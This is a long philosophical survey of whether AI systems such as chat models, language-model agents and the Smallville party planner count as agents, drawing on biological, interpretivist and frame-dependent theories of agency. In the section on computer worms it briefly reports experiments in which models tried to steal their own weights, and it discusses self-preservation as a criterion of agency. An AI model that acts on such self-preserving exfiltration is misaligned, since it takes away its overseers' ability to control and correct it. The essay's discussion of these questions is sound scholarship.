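*Individuality* means that a system produces the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell's chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds those reactions together, so the cell's parts form a unit without anyone having to group them. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them.

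*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system, and not its surroundings, is the source of the interaction. We can't simply ask which side supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. We can't always tell from the movement either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move almost identically in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a system that changes the conditions of its own interaction:

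dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since how each side changes depends on both. The third describes a change that the system makes to one of the conditions, p, during a period T. The diver makes such a change by pushing off the cliff with the leg muscles, going from solid ground to free fall under gravity, while someone blown off the cliff by the wind does not.

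*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that arises from the system's own organisation. A planet's motion isn't normative in this sense, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity.

One example is a bacterium in a pond with more sugar on one side. Its metabolism makes its membrane and replaces its parts, so it meets the first condition. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. It can't detect where the sugar is, only whether the concentration has been rising or falling along the way. When the concentration has been rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the sugar. By changing how often it tumbles, it changes how the water affects it, which meets the second condition. Without food, its reactions would stop and it would fall apart. Reaching the sugar is therefore a success for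 the bacterium, not just for a biologist who wants it to thrive.

A speck of dust in the same pond may also end up beside the sugar, but it does nothing to hold itself together, the current moves it, and no place is better for it than another. A person with a Parkinson's tremor meets two of the conditions, because they are an individual and their own body produces the movement. But the tremor doesn't serve any norm of theirs, so it isn't an action. The definition applies to particular interactions, so the same person is an agent when they reach for a cup.

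| Interaction | Does the system produce itself? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dust drifting in a pond | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |

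Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to one kind of organisation, a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. They call such a network *precarious* because it lasts only as long as its own activity keeps it going. An agent is a network of this kind that adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help it persist.

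### From Jonas to Moreno

The idea goes back to 1953, when Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo corrects its course, but it has no need to hit the ship. An animal chases its prey because its body constantly uses up its own material and has to replace it. In a later essay, Jonas added that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas an artefact has only the identity people grant it.

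Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct Jonas's reasons for believing in natural purposes. First, scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method, which doesn't prove that there are none. Second, given evolution, it is implausible that only humans have them. These are reasons to attribute purposes to simple organisms, but they don't show that a machine can't have any.

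In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing. At first they denied that self-production gave living things purposes. Barrett explains in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that Andreas Weber and Varela reversed this position in 2002, drawing on Jonas to argue that self-production does involve purpose. Di Paolo and others then developed this argument into the theory of norms behind the three conditions.

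*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) describes Alvaro Moreno's distinction between autonomy and agency. On his account, a system is autonomous if it actively maintains its identity, for example by regulating its internal organisation. To be an agent, it must also change its surroundings to its own benefit. A cell that adjusts its chemistry to cope with heat is therefore autonomous, but that adjustment alone doesn't make it an agent.

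In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), Moreno also distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, whether natural or synthetic. Moreno argues that engineers who look for the simplest possible agent by experimenting with artificial systems will still need to study how living things became agents, partly to make sense of paradoxical cases.

### Chat models and language-model agents

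*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models and concludes that the models fail on individuality and normativity, and partly fail on asymmetry.

Language models seem to fall short of the individuality criterion because people build, power and repair them, and their own activity does nothing to keep them going. A model's weights stay the same however good or bad its answer is. It is also hard to say which part of the system would be the individual. The text changes with every word, the network is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing.

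A language-model agent can write such notes for itself, so its earlier behaviour partly shapes its later behaviour. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that this isn't enough. Even with external memory and tools, the underlying model keeps no state of its own, and its behaviour is partly random and sensitive to wording, which they argue makes it difficult to identify one continuing agent. They recommend measuring how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. That would be useful, but a stable identity wouldn't meet the biological condition either, because the agent's files stay intact when it stops working.

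On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that ChatGPT does not risk breaking down if it performs badly, and that the loss function used to train it came from outside. They also say that a model can find its mistakes when asked but never does so otherwise. This last point is weaker for today's coding agents, which often respond to error messages without being asked, though they still have nothing to lose by ignoring them.

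Language models come closest to meeting the asymmetry criterion. A chat model replies only when prompted. Inside a harness, its outputs become its later inputs, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such a system can partly escape its reactive nature. They may understate how far it does. A coding agent that rewrites a configuration file changes the conditions under which it will interact with the server, much as the diver does by jumping.

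Barandiaran and Almendros call a chat model an *interlocutor automaton*, or a "library-that-talks", rather than a mere "stochastic parrot", a label they think distracts people from what language models can do. An automaton can carry out complicated operations without supervision, but it doesn't set its own norms. Adding up a bill, for example, is a task that a person performs as an action and a machine performs as an operation. The model's operations have the structure of purposeful behaviour because it learned from text by people with purposes, and later training keeps those operations within limits that people find sensible.

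They acknowledge that the verdict would differ under a computational theory of mind, which counts drawing inferences from representations as thinking. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence", almost the reverse of Barandiaran's description of current AI as intelligence without agency.

Recent work in the same biological tradition also disagrees about how far AI falls short of minimal agency. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts the conclusion of Barandiaran and Almendros, but finds that conversations with language models still come close to the way two autonomous agents make sense of things together. Soto and Sonnenschein hold the stricter view that only cells, and organisms made of cells, can be agents, because an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, whereas the same software can run on different hardware.

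*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more favourable to reinforcement learning, in which evaluation is part of the system's continuing interaction with its surroundings. Ordinary text prediction lacks this feature, but developers still usually decide what earns a reward in reinforcement learning. *OpenLife* (2026) brings language-model agents into the study of artificial life and takes lifelike autonomy to mean acting in ways that help sustain one's own existence.

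### Must norms come from self-maintenance?

The biological argument against AI agency has these steps:

1. A system acts only if it can succeed or fail by a standard of its own.
2. A standard is a system's own only if it comes from the system's need to maintain itself.
3. Chat models and language-model agents don't have to maintain themselves.
4. So they don't act, and they are not agents.

Three cases put pressure on premise 2.

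Suppose a factory delivery robot must reach a charger before its battery runs out. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes a robot's goals from operating conditions, such as having fuel, that it must act to restore when they fail. The robot can't drive without charge and can't charge without driving, so it seems to contain a small precarious network. A defender of the biological view could reply that a starved cell falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery stays unharmed until someone plugs it in. Soto and Sonnenschein would add that the robot can't produce its own hardware.

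If we do count the robot, we get the odd result that reaching the charger would be its own success, but making deliveries, which it does all day, would not. We could fix this by letting the robot earn its electricity through deliveries. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which applies the three conditions to a software agent on a public blockchain, similarly treats normativity only as an economic precondition, presumably that the agent can cover its own costs. But then we could give a coding agent goals of its own by making it pay for its electricity, without changing how it writes code.

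A hunger striker who is ready to die is clearly an agent, even though the strike threatens their survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain this because they don't require the network to be biological. People also maintain habits and a psychological identity, and someone may die to preserve that identity.

This answer makes it harder to exclude AI. A chat model's persona also keeps itself going to some extent, since each reply stays in the conversation record and makes another reply in the same character more likely. If someone deleted the record, that character might disappear. A defender of excluding AI could say that the persona does nothing to protect itself when it starts to slip. That may be true of most personas, but it needs to be tested, and the argument no longer depends on whether the system has a metabolism.

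The third case is a computer worm that copies itself to other machines and hides from antivirus software. It persists very well, but it doesn't maintain itself, because a copy left on a disk won't decay and the infected computers do all the work of running it. Soto and Sonnenschein similarly say that viruses merely look like agents, because they replicate only by using a host cell.

The worm shows why self-preservation isn't enough for agency on the biological view. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* mentions experiments in which models tried to steal their own weights when they had the chance. A model might do this because it can't finish a task if someone replaces it. It would then be protecting itself to reach a goal, whereas a bacterium has goals because it has to maintain itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) lists self-preservation among five functional criteria for real digital agents,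 along with starting actions, psychological continuity, responding to reasons and a stable personality. But software that monitors and protects its own operation could meet the self-preservation criterion without producing any part of itself.

### Being alive and having something to lose

Functionalists, who define agency by what a system's states do, can reply that the biological view confuses acting with being alive. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* distinguishes autonomy in means (working out how to reach a given goal) from autonomy in ends (setting one's own goals). It requires only the first for what it calls *functional agency*. A system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when those outcomes change. A coding agent could do all this without being alive.

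Defenders of the biological criteria reply that nothing counts as failure for a system that has nothing at stake. If a coding agent's tests fail, the programmer may lose an afternoon, but the agent loses nothing. Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether an AI system's actions had succeeded, the system or its creator.

The biological account is especially good at explaining mistakes. Bacteria swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. From their movement alone, we could say either that they wanted food and made a mistake, or that they wanted the chemical and got it. If their norms come from self-maintenance, swimming towards the chemical was a mistake.

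It isn't obvious why falling apart should count as failure for the bacterium either. In a candle, heat melts the wax, wax vapour feeds the flame, and the flame produces heat. Each process would stop without the others, so the flame seems to be a precarious network, yet few people would say that a draught is bad *for the flame*. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a flame doesn't regulate its interactions with its surroundings. That explains why it isn't an agent, but they derive norms from self-maintenance, so the flame should still have norms. If the flame has no norms because it lacks regulation, then a coding agent, which regulates its behaviour a great deal, has part of what the flame is missing.

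Barrett finds a problematic ambiguity in how theorists in this tradition define value and normativity, and the flame may be an example of the trouble it causes. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) avoids this ambiguity by requiring both a self-maintaining organisation and an internal objective. Farnsworth thinks only organisms have shown both so far. But if an objective is a separate requirement, self-maintenance alone doesn't explain where goals come from. Premise 2 therefore seems more plausible as an account of how the first goals arose than as a condition every agent must meet.

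### An organisation that nobody has to notice

The biological view is realist, because whether a set of processes sustains itself doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Bacteria sustained themselves for billions of years before anyone existed to interpret them. Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an observer can't be what makes something an individual, because the observer is an individual too and would need a second observer to pick it out, and so on without end. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that an agent exists only when someone interprets it as one, but not for Dennett, who thinks the pattern is there whether or not anyone looks.

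*A Matter of Time* (2026) criticizes some biologists and philosophers for treating agency as an irreducible property of life that appears once matter crosses a fuzzy threshold. This criticism applies less to Barandiaran and colleagues than to most, because their definition mentions neither life nor agency. It specifies which processes to look for and how those processes must depend on one another.

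Applying the definition still involves some choices. A beaver depends on its dam and the dam depends on the beaver, so the dam might be part of the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues leave such cases open, and admit that modellers often have to choose what to treat as a condition of the interaction and what to treat as an ordinary variable. (Abel and colleagues argue that all the conditions depend on choices like these.)

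The same question arises for a company that sells access to a language model and uses the income to pay for electricity, repairs and staff. The model doesn't maintain itself, but the company, including its staff and models, arguably does. We can choose which of the two to assess, but our choice doesn't change which of them would stop working if the income stopped, or what each does to prevent that.

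## Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Someone who studies beavers has to decide whether the dam is part of the beaver before asking what the beaver does to its surroundings. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think that every question about agency is like this. They argue that a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that someone has to make before assessing it:

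1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
2. To judge whether a system meets these conditions, we first have to choose where to draw its boundary, which causes to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.
3. These choices are arbitrary.
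4. So whether a system has agency depends on an arbitrary choice of frame.

The conditions are largely those of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, with adaptation listed separately from goals.

### Four choices

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If the person is feeling their way through a dark room, the stick works like part of the arm, and the surroundings begin at its tip. If they are examining the stick, it belongs to the surroundings.

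We can also draw the boundary of a neural network in several places. Abel and colleagues cite work by Jiang, who points out that we could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. This choice can change whether the system counts as optimal. Suppose a network visits two rooms equally often. The reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other, but the early layers give the same output for both. If the system is only the last layers, it receives the same input in both rooms, so the best possible success rate is 50%. If it is the whole network, its input differs between the rooms, so the best possible rate is 100%. A network that succeeds half the time is therefore optimal with the first boundary and poor with the second.

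It also matters whether the boundary includes the random number generator. If it does, a coding agent that draws its tokens at random fails McGregor and colleagues' test of unique optimality, because only deterministic policies pass. If the generator is outside, the random numbers are part of the agent's input, and the agent passes because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

To judge where an action comes from, we have to decide which causes to consider. If we consider only a collapsing wall, we might say the wall is doing something. If we add the wrecking ball and its operator, we see that the wall isn't the source. The result of Kenton and colleagues' causal test likewise depends on which variables are included.

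We have to choose a standard for goals because any output fits some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues infer that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. On adaptation, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive therefore depends on what we count as a change.

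Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They do not define a frame of reference mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, but they recommend both as next steps.

### How many verdicts change?

They qualify their supporting claims more than their conclusion. They say that "nearly all" agents allow several plausible boundaries, that "there exist cases" where the choice of variables decides whether there is an agent, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. If these claims are true, whether a system is an agent depends on the frame in some cases, but may not in others.

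We can test this with a lenient and a strict option for each of three choices:

| Choice | Lenient option | Strict option |
|---|---|---|
| Which causes to consider | The system and what it affects | Also whoever set it up or gave it instructions |
| What counts as a goal | Any outcome it regularly brings about | Only an outcome that helps us predict what it will do in new situations |
| What counts as adapting | Any change of output when its input changes | Only a change in the rule that links input to output |

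Together these make eight frames. A working thermostat is an agent if we choose every lenient option. It isn't one if agency requires it to change its rule, and perhaps not if we consider the householder who set the dial. A person whose partner has asked them to buy milk is an agent in all eight frames, because they could refuse, would try another shop if the first were closed, and can learn new ways of shopping. A lectern is not an agent in any frame, because its output never changes.

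So a verdict can require a frame and still be the same across frames. However, someone could add a ninth frame in which the lectern might pass, perhaps one that follows the wood for centuries as damp warps it. To say that the lectern fails in every *reasonable* frame, we need a way to tell which frames are reasonable.

### Are the choices arbitrary?

Having several options doesn't make a choice arbitrary. A hiker choosing between a road map and a contour map has a good reason to take the contour map if she wants to avoid steep hills. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If that principle is sound, the third premise of their argument is false. They may mean only that the four conditions don't tell us which frame to choose, which is more plausible. But then agency could still depend on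 a frame that we have good reasons to choose.

Sometimes the system narrows the choice of reference frame. According to *A Matter of Time*, the structures that keep an organism going decay and are replaced on characteristic timescales. Someone who watched a cell for a millionth of a second would stop too soon to see it maintain itself.

Dennett accepts that two cultures with different interests might attribute quite different beliefs and desires to the same person. Both sets could still describe real patterns, like the two that Jones and Brown find in the same dots. On this view, people's interests determine which pattern they look for, but not whether that pattern exists.

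Some work published since *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (February 2025) makes the choices more explicit. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), an observer has to specify what counts as outside the system, which large-scale states to track, how far ahead to look, and what the system does to maintain itself. The system is then an agent if it can stay within safe limits, the large-scale description remains stable for long enough, and its actions can affect what is outside. Whether the last condition holds can depend on how far ahead the observer looks. A thermostat's switch makes no noticeable difference to a room after one second, but it does after half an hour. The paper denies that this dependence is "an arbitrary observer effect", since the choices are part of specifying what is being studied, and it compares systems only under matching choices.

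### Agents at a level of abstraction

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had defended a similar view two decades earlier. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, define a *level of abstraction* as a set of *observables*, features that an observer has decided to record, each with a specified range of values. A wine taster might record colour and acidity, while a buyer records price and supplier. At a given level, something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

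- *Interactive*: it can respond to a stimulus by changing state.
- *Autonomous*: it can change state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptable*: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Someone who watches a stone for ten seconds from ten metres away won't see it interact with anything. Over a longer period, the stone erodes, absorbs heat by day and gives it off at night. A program that learns can meet all three conditions for a user who sees only what it does. But Floridi and Sanders say that someone who reads its code will find that it simply follows rules, and so isn't adaptable.

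*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) had a partly ethical purpose. It argued that software and organisations can be moral agents, able to do good or evil, without having free will, mental states or responsibility.

Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, calls this view pluralism without relativism, because we can rank levels of abstraction by how well they fit together, how fully they use the available data, and how well they meet the demands of explanation and prediction. Floridi thinks the question of whether something is an agent has no sensible answer without a stated level, so someone who says that a stone is an agent must state the level. Others can then reply that this level is useless for the purpose at hand.

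The three conditions are less convincing than the general method. Floridi and Sanders say that a pendulum appears autonomous if we leave out gravity and air resistance, becomes adaptive if we include air resistance, and becomes interactive if we also record its whistling. The pendulum then seems to meet all three conditions, though few people would call it an agent. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also criticises these conditions and their use to define moral agents.

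The example of the program's code also raises a problem. If neuroscientists discovered fixed rules by which connections between neurons change, people would also be "simply following rules" at that level. We could accept that people are agents at one level and not at another, but it seems more natural to say that a system can adapt *by* following fixed rules.

### Translating between frames

The train passenger and the person on the platform can convert their figures for the suitcase's speed by adding or subtracting 100 kilometres an hour. A more complicated rule applies near the speed of light. They also agree on some figures without converting anything. If a trolley rolls towards the suitcase at 5 kilometres an hour on the train, the person on the platform measures 105 for the trolley and 100 for the suitcase, and both find that the gap is closing at 5 kilometres an hour.

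If agency depends on a frame in the same way, there should be rules for converting a description in one frame into a description in another. Floridi and Sanders offer something like this. They specify which values at one level correspond to which values at another, and require that a detailed description never allow anything that the coarser one rules out. For example, each colour of a traffic light corresponds to a band of wavelengths. The wavelength determines the colour, but the colour only narrows the wavelength to a band. This conversion therefore loses information in one direction, unlike conversion between speeds, which works both ways.

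Combining levels can sometimes recover what each leaves out. Floridi imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures look almost random. Someone who sees only the rows has similar problems, but the two observers can reconstruct the whole game by combining their records. Similarly, observers who use different causal variables can often combine them into a fuller model and test the system again. Causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one, seems a promising source of conversion rules. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) draws on this research and cites Abel and colleagues.

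Conversion doesn't settle every disagreement, though. In 1961, Donald Michie described a machine made of about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and contained coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, then removed beads for the moves played after a loss and added some after a win. Suppose a box contains two red beads and two blue ones, and the machine loses after playing red. The operator removes one red bead, so the chance of playing red in that position falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

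An observer who sees only the games will say the machine's rule has changed, while one who can see into the boxes will say it hasn't, because the chance of playing red is still the number of red beads divided by the total. Anyone who knows how many beads are in the box can work out what the other observer will see, so the two observers agree about everything the machine will do. They disagree only about whether a change in the beads counts as a change in the rule.

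The comparison between agency and velocity, which is measured relative to a frame of reference, works best for boundaries and causal variables. For goals and adaptation, different "frames" may just be different definitions, in which case it is hardly surprising that the verdict depends on which one we use. Two people can likewise agree that someone is 180 centimetres in height but disagree about whether that person is tall, because they have different standards. We can avoid much of this ambiguity by reporting which changes in a system's situation alter its behaviour, and how.

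Floridi accepts that some levels, such as the wine taster's and the buyer's, may be impossible to translate into each other. If this is true of two frames for agency, the comparison with velocity fails.

### Who interprets the first interpreter?

Critics of interpretivism sometimes raise a *regress objection*:

1. Something is an agent only if an interpreter treats it as one.
2. Only an agent can be an interpreter.
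3. So the first interpreter needed an earlier interpreter to make it an agent, which is impossible.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, accept Barandiaran and colleagues' version of this argument, which is about who draws the boundary around an individual. They add that predicting behaviour with the intentional stance doesn't reveal its causes, and that whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the level of agency an observer has in mind, from pursuing a goal to generating new ones. In their account, an agent has a higher level with its own laws, which sets targets for lower-level processes. They use this to explain how an action starts, but they take the boundary between the system and its surroundings for granted, so their account doesn't solve the boundary problem.

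Dennett says the Martians must regard themselves as having beliefs, and he applies this to anyone who observes, theorises, predicts and communicates. Such beings can also take the physical stance towards themselves, but they can't give up the intentional stance altogether. This suggests that the first interpreter would need no earlier one, because it would interpret itself. Dennett considers whether some intelligent beings might never predict or communicate, and replies that he can't see what would lead us to call them intelligent.

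This isn't enough to answer the objection. Even if we can't avoid regarding ourselves as agents, we might be wrong, just as some optical illusions make us see two equal lines as different lengths even when we know they are equal. Regarding oneself as an agent is itself an intentional state. If a system has such states only because someone interprets it as having them, the first interpreter would have to interpret itself before it could interpret anything. The answer also doesn't cover a simple animal that pursued food long before anything on Earth could predict or communicate.

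Dennett's better reply is to reject the first premise. For him, how well the intentional stance would work doesn't depend on whether anyone adopts it. Likewise, the suitcase moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform even if the platform is empty. A frame of reference is not an observer, so Abel and colleagues can also say that a system is an agent relative to a frame that nobody has ever used.

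The second premise is also doubtful. A program that isn't an agent can use MacDermott and colleagues' formula to calculate correctly how well a goal predicts a mouse's movements. Floridi similarly separates levels of abstraction from the people who use them, and notes that a thermometer has one built in.

The regress is a more serious problem for Timaite and Castelle, who regard agency as a status that people attribute to one another. The first people to attribute it must have been able to do so before anyone had attributed it to them. Timaite and Castelle could reply that attributing a status doesn't require agency, only social creatures that respond to one another in certain ways. But they would then have to explain why responding to others in those ways isn't already a kind of agency.

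## What each view says about contested AI systems

The table shows which of the main criteria for agency each of five systems meets. A "yes" means that the system meets that criterion, but not necessarily that it is an agent, because many philosophers require more than one.

| System | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Does it adapt when its actions have new effects? | Does it have the right mechanism? | Are its purposes its own? | Does it maintain itself? |
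|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely, since "it switches on when the room is cold" predicts as much | No, it leaves a cooler running in a cold room | No, it doesn't compare options | No, the householder sets the dial | No, it can't repair its parts |
| Chess program | Yes, wanting to win predicts moves in countless positions | Yes, if it reads the rules from a file and searches | Yes, if comparing outcomes is enough, but no if it must also have learned | No, if programmers wrote its scoring rule | No, its code stays the same whether it wins or loses |
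| Gridworld policy | Yes, if the goal predicts its route from new squares | No, it walks into a wall if someone swaps the controls | Unclear, it learned from reward but may have no model | Perhaps, since training can produce a goal nobody intended | No, its weights don't decay |
| Chat model | Partly, beliefs predict its answers better than desires do | Sometimes, if the conversation reveals the change | Unclear, it can plan a line of verse, but that isn't a lasting goal | Perhaps, though a prompt can change its role | No, a bad answer doesn't damage it |
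| Language-model agent | Mostly, its task predicts many different steps | Often, given evidence of the change | Unclear, it may store goals in files, but the network may not follow them | Disputed, since a user sets the task but the agent finds the means | No, its files survive when it stops |

The biological criterion excludes all five systems, and the thermostat does badly on every test. The other criteria disagree about the remaining four systems.

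Realists disagree about whether the chess program is an agent. Those who require a search through possible outcomes can count it as one, while those who require it to care about winning can't. *Desire homuncularism* takes the second view of AlphaGo, whose model of the game is complex but whose goal is as "thin" as a thermostat's. The paper uses Keith Frankish's description of such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing, and suggests that language models may also fit this description.

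The disagreement about the gridworld policy is smaller than it looks. The policy's goal predicts its moves very well until someone swaps the controls, and badly after that. An interpretivist who also tries to predict its moves with the controls swapped will agree with Kenton and colleagues that the policy does poorly.

A chat model and a language-model agent may use the same network, so any difference between them comes from what developers have added. Shanahan points out that a simple chat model can't go and look when we ask it whether a pot is full of water. He thinks we can use the word "belief" less cautiously as developers add images, cameras and robot bodies. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a chat model's representations separately from its dispositions to act, and find the evidence on dispositions suggestive but not decisive.

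### An agent that plans a party

*AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, is the fullest attempt to apply the rival theories to one kind of AI system. They discuss language agents that other researchers built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory. The software records what the agent observes in a file, and a language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

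One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Whether it *wanted* a party depends on what wanting is:

| Theory | What it takes to want a party | Does the agent want one? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A tendency to act in ways that would bring about a party if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
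| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense if one wants a party | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal representation of the party that causes suitable actions | Yes |
| Common-sense functionalism | A state that does what people ordinarily take desires to do | Yes |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that desires have in a scientific theory of human minds | Perhaps not |
| Wide dispositionalism | The right tendencies, including tendencies to have conscious experiences | Borderline, if it isn't conscious |
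| Hedonic theory | A tendency to feel pleasure when it seems that there is a party | No, if it can't be conscious |

Representationalism demands more of a system's internal structure than the other theories do, so it is surprising that the party planner fits it so well. Fodor had to suppose that the brain contains sentences, but the party planner's sentences are stored in a file, in English, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini jokingly call its language of thought. Those sentences affect what the planner does.

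The agreement of four theories is weaker support than it sounds, since narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism rely on almost the same evidence. The representationalist's "yes" also assumes that a sentence about wanting something works as a desire, and Shkolnikov's trading experiment showed that it doesn't always. The party planner did much better, because it took many different steps that all led towards a party. But those steps are behavioural evidence, so the behaviour is what shows that the sentence works as a desire.

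Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a marionette. However complex its behavior, even an interpretationist wouldn't say it has desires. They suggest this is because the explanation of everything it does includes the puppeteer's thoughts about what it should do. They use the same condition to exclude characters in a novel, and companies such as Microsoft, which can sue a rival only if some lawyer thinks about filing the papers.

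This condition may also exclude the party planner. The software gives a language model a character's memories and goals and prompts it to say what the character would do next, much as the novelist does. If the language model has beliefs about what the character would do, the character is a marionette and fails the condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to be an agent, but it could have beliefs without desires. They might do better to say that the model is part of the agent, whereas the puppeteer is not part of the marionette.

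Their main conclusion is that if a life goes better when desires are satisfied, and language agents have desires, then those agents' lives can go well or badly, perhaps even if they feel nothing. They compare us to someone offered ten dollars to press a button that has a 10% chance of torturing a real person. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* replies that the leading versions of the main theories of welfare don't imply that language agents have welfare. Veit argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that a system must be sentient to have welfare. Someone could accept either objection and still think that the party planner is an agent.

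### What "really" denies

People who say that the party planner doesn't *really* want a party may be denying quite different things.

They may mean that the system is playing a part. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the crown of Scotland, but does want to give a good performance. Taken literally, then, this objection replaces one goal with another, and the system is still an agent. A novel is a better comparison than an actor for someone who thinks that nothing in the system is pretending.

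Fictionalists may mean that we are the ones pretending. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats our talk about chatbots as make-believe. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears can agree on how many bears there are without believing in any of them. Similarly, a user could find it useful to say that a chatbot "wants to help" without thinking it true.

People who deny that an AI system has agency may mean that its goal belongs to someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within "pre-programmed objectives". This reason fits the party planner, whose goal someone typed in, but it fits the game network less well, since that network learned to run past the coin without anyone programming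 it to.

Or they may mean that the system feels nothing. *What does it mean to have a mind?*, by pauldfr, discusses Anthropic research in which Claude began "representing" stress when it found that it had limited resources for a task. The researchers said they weren't claiming that Claude is conscious. Someone could deny that Claude feels stress and still accept that representing stress might change what Claude does next.

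People use "really" to deny many different things, so two people can argue over the word while agreeing on every fact. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes a talk on how language models make medical decisions. An audience member objected to the word "beliefs" because it isn't clear that models have beliefs as people do. The speaker answered that the study needed beliefs to work out what the models were trying to achieve, and that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either. Each could have accepted everything the other said about the models. Similarly, Facal says that AI researchers often call something an agent without implying that it has experiences or serious moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean more by the word.

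The programmer and colleague who argued over the coding agent could find out whether they disagree by restating their claims without the word "wants". If the programmer meant that the agent would keep trying other ways to make the tests pass, and the colleague meant that it felt no frustration when the tests failed, each can accept the other's claim. But if the colleague also expects the agent to give up when the configuration file is locked, they disagree about something they can test.

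### Quasi-beliefs and dimensions of agency

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary for people who want to set aside the argument about words. A system has a *quasi-belief* that something is true if its behaviour can be appropriately interpreted as that of someone who believes it. *Quasi-desires* are defined the same way. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the language models we talk to as quasi-agents, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

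An interpretivist defines belief in the same way, but Chalmers offers the definition only as the meaning of a new word and takes no position on whether a quasi-belief is a belief. People have quasi-beliefs too, so the prefix doesn't mean "fake". The claim that a system has only quasi-beliefs goes further than the claim that it has at least quasi-beliefs, and needs a separate argument.

The drawback is that we learn very little about a system from the fact that it has quasi-beliefs. Chalmers calls them "cheap" and says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about its user. Congdon adds that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and doubts that anything so easily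 reversed is a psychological state. A defender of quasi-beliefs could reply that enough of a model's behaviour stays the same across prompts, or that the villain is a new quasi-agent. Congdon would prefer to say that models "predict" and "steer". But a system that steers must steer towards something, so describing models this way still seems to attribute goals to them.

If quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires predict everything a system does, the realist also has to explain what real beliefs and desires would add.

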